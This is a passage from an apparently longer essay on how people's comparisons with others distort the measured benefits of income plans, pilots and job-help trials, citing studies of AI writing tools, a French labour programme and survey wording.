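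The result for Plan C depends just as much on the reference group. People whose incomes double always become more satisfied if they compare themselves only with one another. If they compare themselves only with people whose incomes quadruple, they become less satisfied whenever b is larger than a. If they compare themselves with the national average, they are more satisfied under Plan B than under Plan C in every row, which someone imagining twice as much money might not expect. A fall in their satisfaction wouldn't by itself make Plan C bad, since they could still buy twice as much medicine or free time.

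These figures become less reliable as incomes rise beyond the range that surveys have covered. A quarter of the respondents in Oparina and colleagues' worldwide data had more than about $11,500 a year, adjusted for household size and prices. Four times that is $46,000, still well within the data. But only 1% had more than $75,000, and one in a thousand had more than $372,600. Someone whose income quadrupled from $100,000 to $400,000 would have more than nearly everyone Gallup interviewed. The slope also became somewhat steeper when the researchers dropped the richest and poorest 1% in each country. They note that this would fit the richest 1% being less satisfied than the curve predicts. Quadrupling a very high income may therefore add less than 0.55 points, even for one person.

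The data provide even less evidence about a whole society at such incomes. The few respondents who earn $200,000 live among people who earn much less, so their answers reflect an advantage that those around them lack. No country's typical resident earns that much, so nobody has observed a whole society at that level. Applying the equation to Drexler's thousandfold growth also gives absurd results. At 0.40 points per log unit, one person's thousandfold gain would add about 2.8 points, which would take someone now at 8 past the top of the ladder.

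### What a pilot measures

A government that doubts such calculations may want to try a plan on a small scale first. The pilot can succeed even if the full plan would disappoint, because a benefit given to only a few people also raises their standing relative to everyone else.

Giving the benefit to a larger share of people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a pilot raises the incomes of half the people in a town by one log unit, everyone compares themselves only with the rest of the town, and a and b are both 0.20. Participants gain 0.30 points and the others lose 0.10. Researchers who subtract one group's change from the other's will report an effect of 0.40, which is a + b, but giving the benefit to everyone would add only 0.20. They would get the same 0.40 if the pilot covered a tenth of the town or nine-tenths, because as the share grows, participants gain less standing and the others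 lose more by the same amount.

Competition for jobs creates a similar problem in trials of help for jobseekers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports on 480,948 people who signed up to an online job platform in the summer of 2021. The half randomly chosen to get software that suggested corrections to their résumés were 8% more likely to find work than the rest. The researchers can't tell how many of these jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants, though they expect the number to be small.

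Some of the benefit might survive if everyone had the software. Employers were as satisfied with the workers who had received help (8.84 out of 10) as with the others (8.835). Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helps employers see who suits a job. If so, general use of the software could improve matches between workers and jobs as well as change who gets hired.

A cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, where the average job drew about 51 bids, had less encouraging results. It tailored a letter to a job with one click, but only members on certain paid plans could use it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimate that access made an applicant 5.2% more likely to hear back from an employer, although this result didn't hold up in every check. Meanwhile, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, even for letters written without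 the tool. Employers relied more on workers' past reviews, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages. The tool may therefore have given its users a small gain while doing little for applicants as a whole, though eight months of data can't rule out later effects. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) documented a similar decline on the same platform. They also modelled a market in which tailored letters take no effort to write, so employers can no longer use a good letter to judge who is suited to the job.

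None of these studies measured satisfaction, so they are evidence about competition, not envy. Pilots can also make a plan look worse than it is. A telephone is of little use to the first few owners, and vaccinating a handful of people does little to stop an epidemic. In Kenya, even households that received no cash gained when their neighbours spent theirs.

### Trials, questions and stages

The most direct remedy is to give the benefit to whole communities and compare them with communities that don't get it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, also varied the share of people helped, using a French programme that helped educated young people find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of jobseekers to help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose which jobseekers would get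 the help.

After eight months, unemployed young people in the programme were more likely to have found a stable job than those who got no help. But the gains didn't last, and some seem to have come from taking jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial, which would have helped some people in each town, would have made it look considerably better.

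Researchers could use the same design to study satisfaction. The difference in satisfaction between towns where everyone benefits and towns where nobody does would estimate a. In towns where half the people benefit, the difference between those who benefit and those who don't would estimate a + b. This works only if people compare themselves only with others in the same town. If a quarter of their comparison is with people elsewhere, the first estimate will be a + b/4. When both weights are 0.20, that is 0.25 instead of 0.20. Such trials also need many communities, and they can't reproduce changes in national prices or in competition for places at national universities.

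Changing the questions people answer before a plan begins is much easier. An interviewer can describe everyone's new situation instead of asking "How would you feel if your income doubled?" The description might include what friends own, what an ordinary car is like and how much other families bid for flats near good schools. Adding only "and everyone else's income doubles too" may not be enough, since many students who knew that the whole class would get 10 extra points still expected to benefit.

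Stressing rank can also make people give it too much weight. Someone who reads "your income would double, but you would still be only average" may concentrate on being average and forget that the money could buy a safer car. Similarly, people who imagined eating potato chips next to chocolate exaggerated how much the contrast would affect their enjoyment, when it hardly mattered during actual eating. A reviewer could randomly assign people to three groups and ask the first about a private raise, the second about a shared raise described neutrally, and the third about a shared raise described in a way that stresses rank. If the second and third groups answer very differently, the wording is strongly affecting the forecasts, and the reviewer shouldn't rely on either group's answers.

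Staged adoption replaces some of the forecasting with experience. East Germans' forecasts became accurate on average only after about four years of reunification, so people who have lived with the first stage of a plan may be better judges of the next. But the first stage is still partly a private gain, and people who are waiting may be hopeful or resentful. Reviews also need dates and conditions that everyone knows beforehand, because a government will find it hard to take back a benefit that people have come to expect. Some changes, such as closing the old hospitals, can happen in stages only if the plan keeps the old system running.

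Staging also conflicts with Drexler's argument for settling the whole expansion in one decision, because every review gives people a chance to reopen the fight over shares. Agreeing on the division at the start and staging only the delivery could avoid this. If whole towns then join in random order, each stage also serves as a community trial while some towns are still waiting. After the last town joins, researchers can compare people only with their own past answers, and stricter ratings could again hide a real gain.
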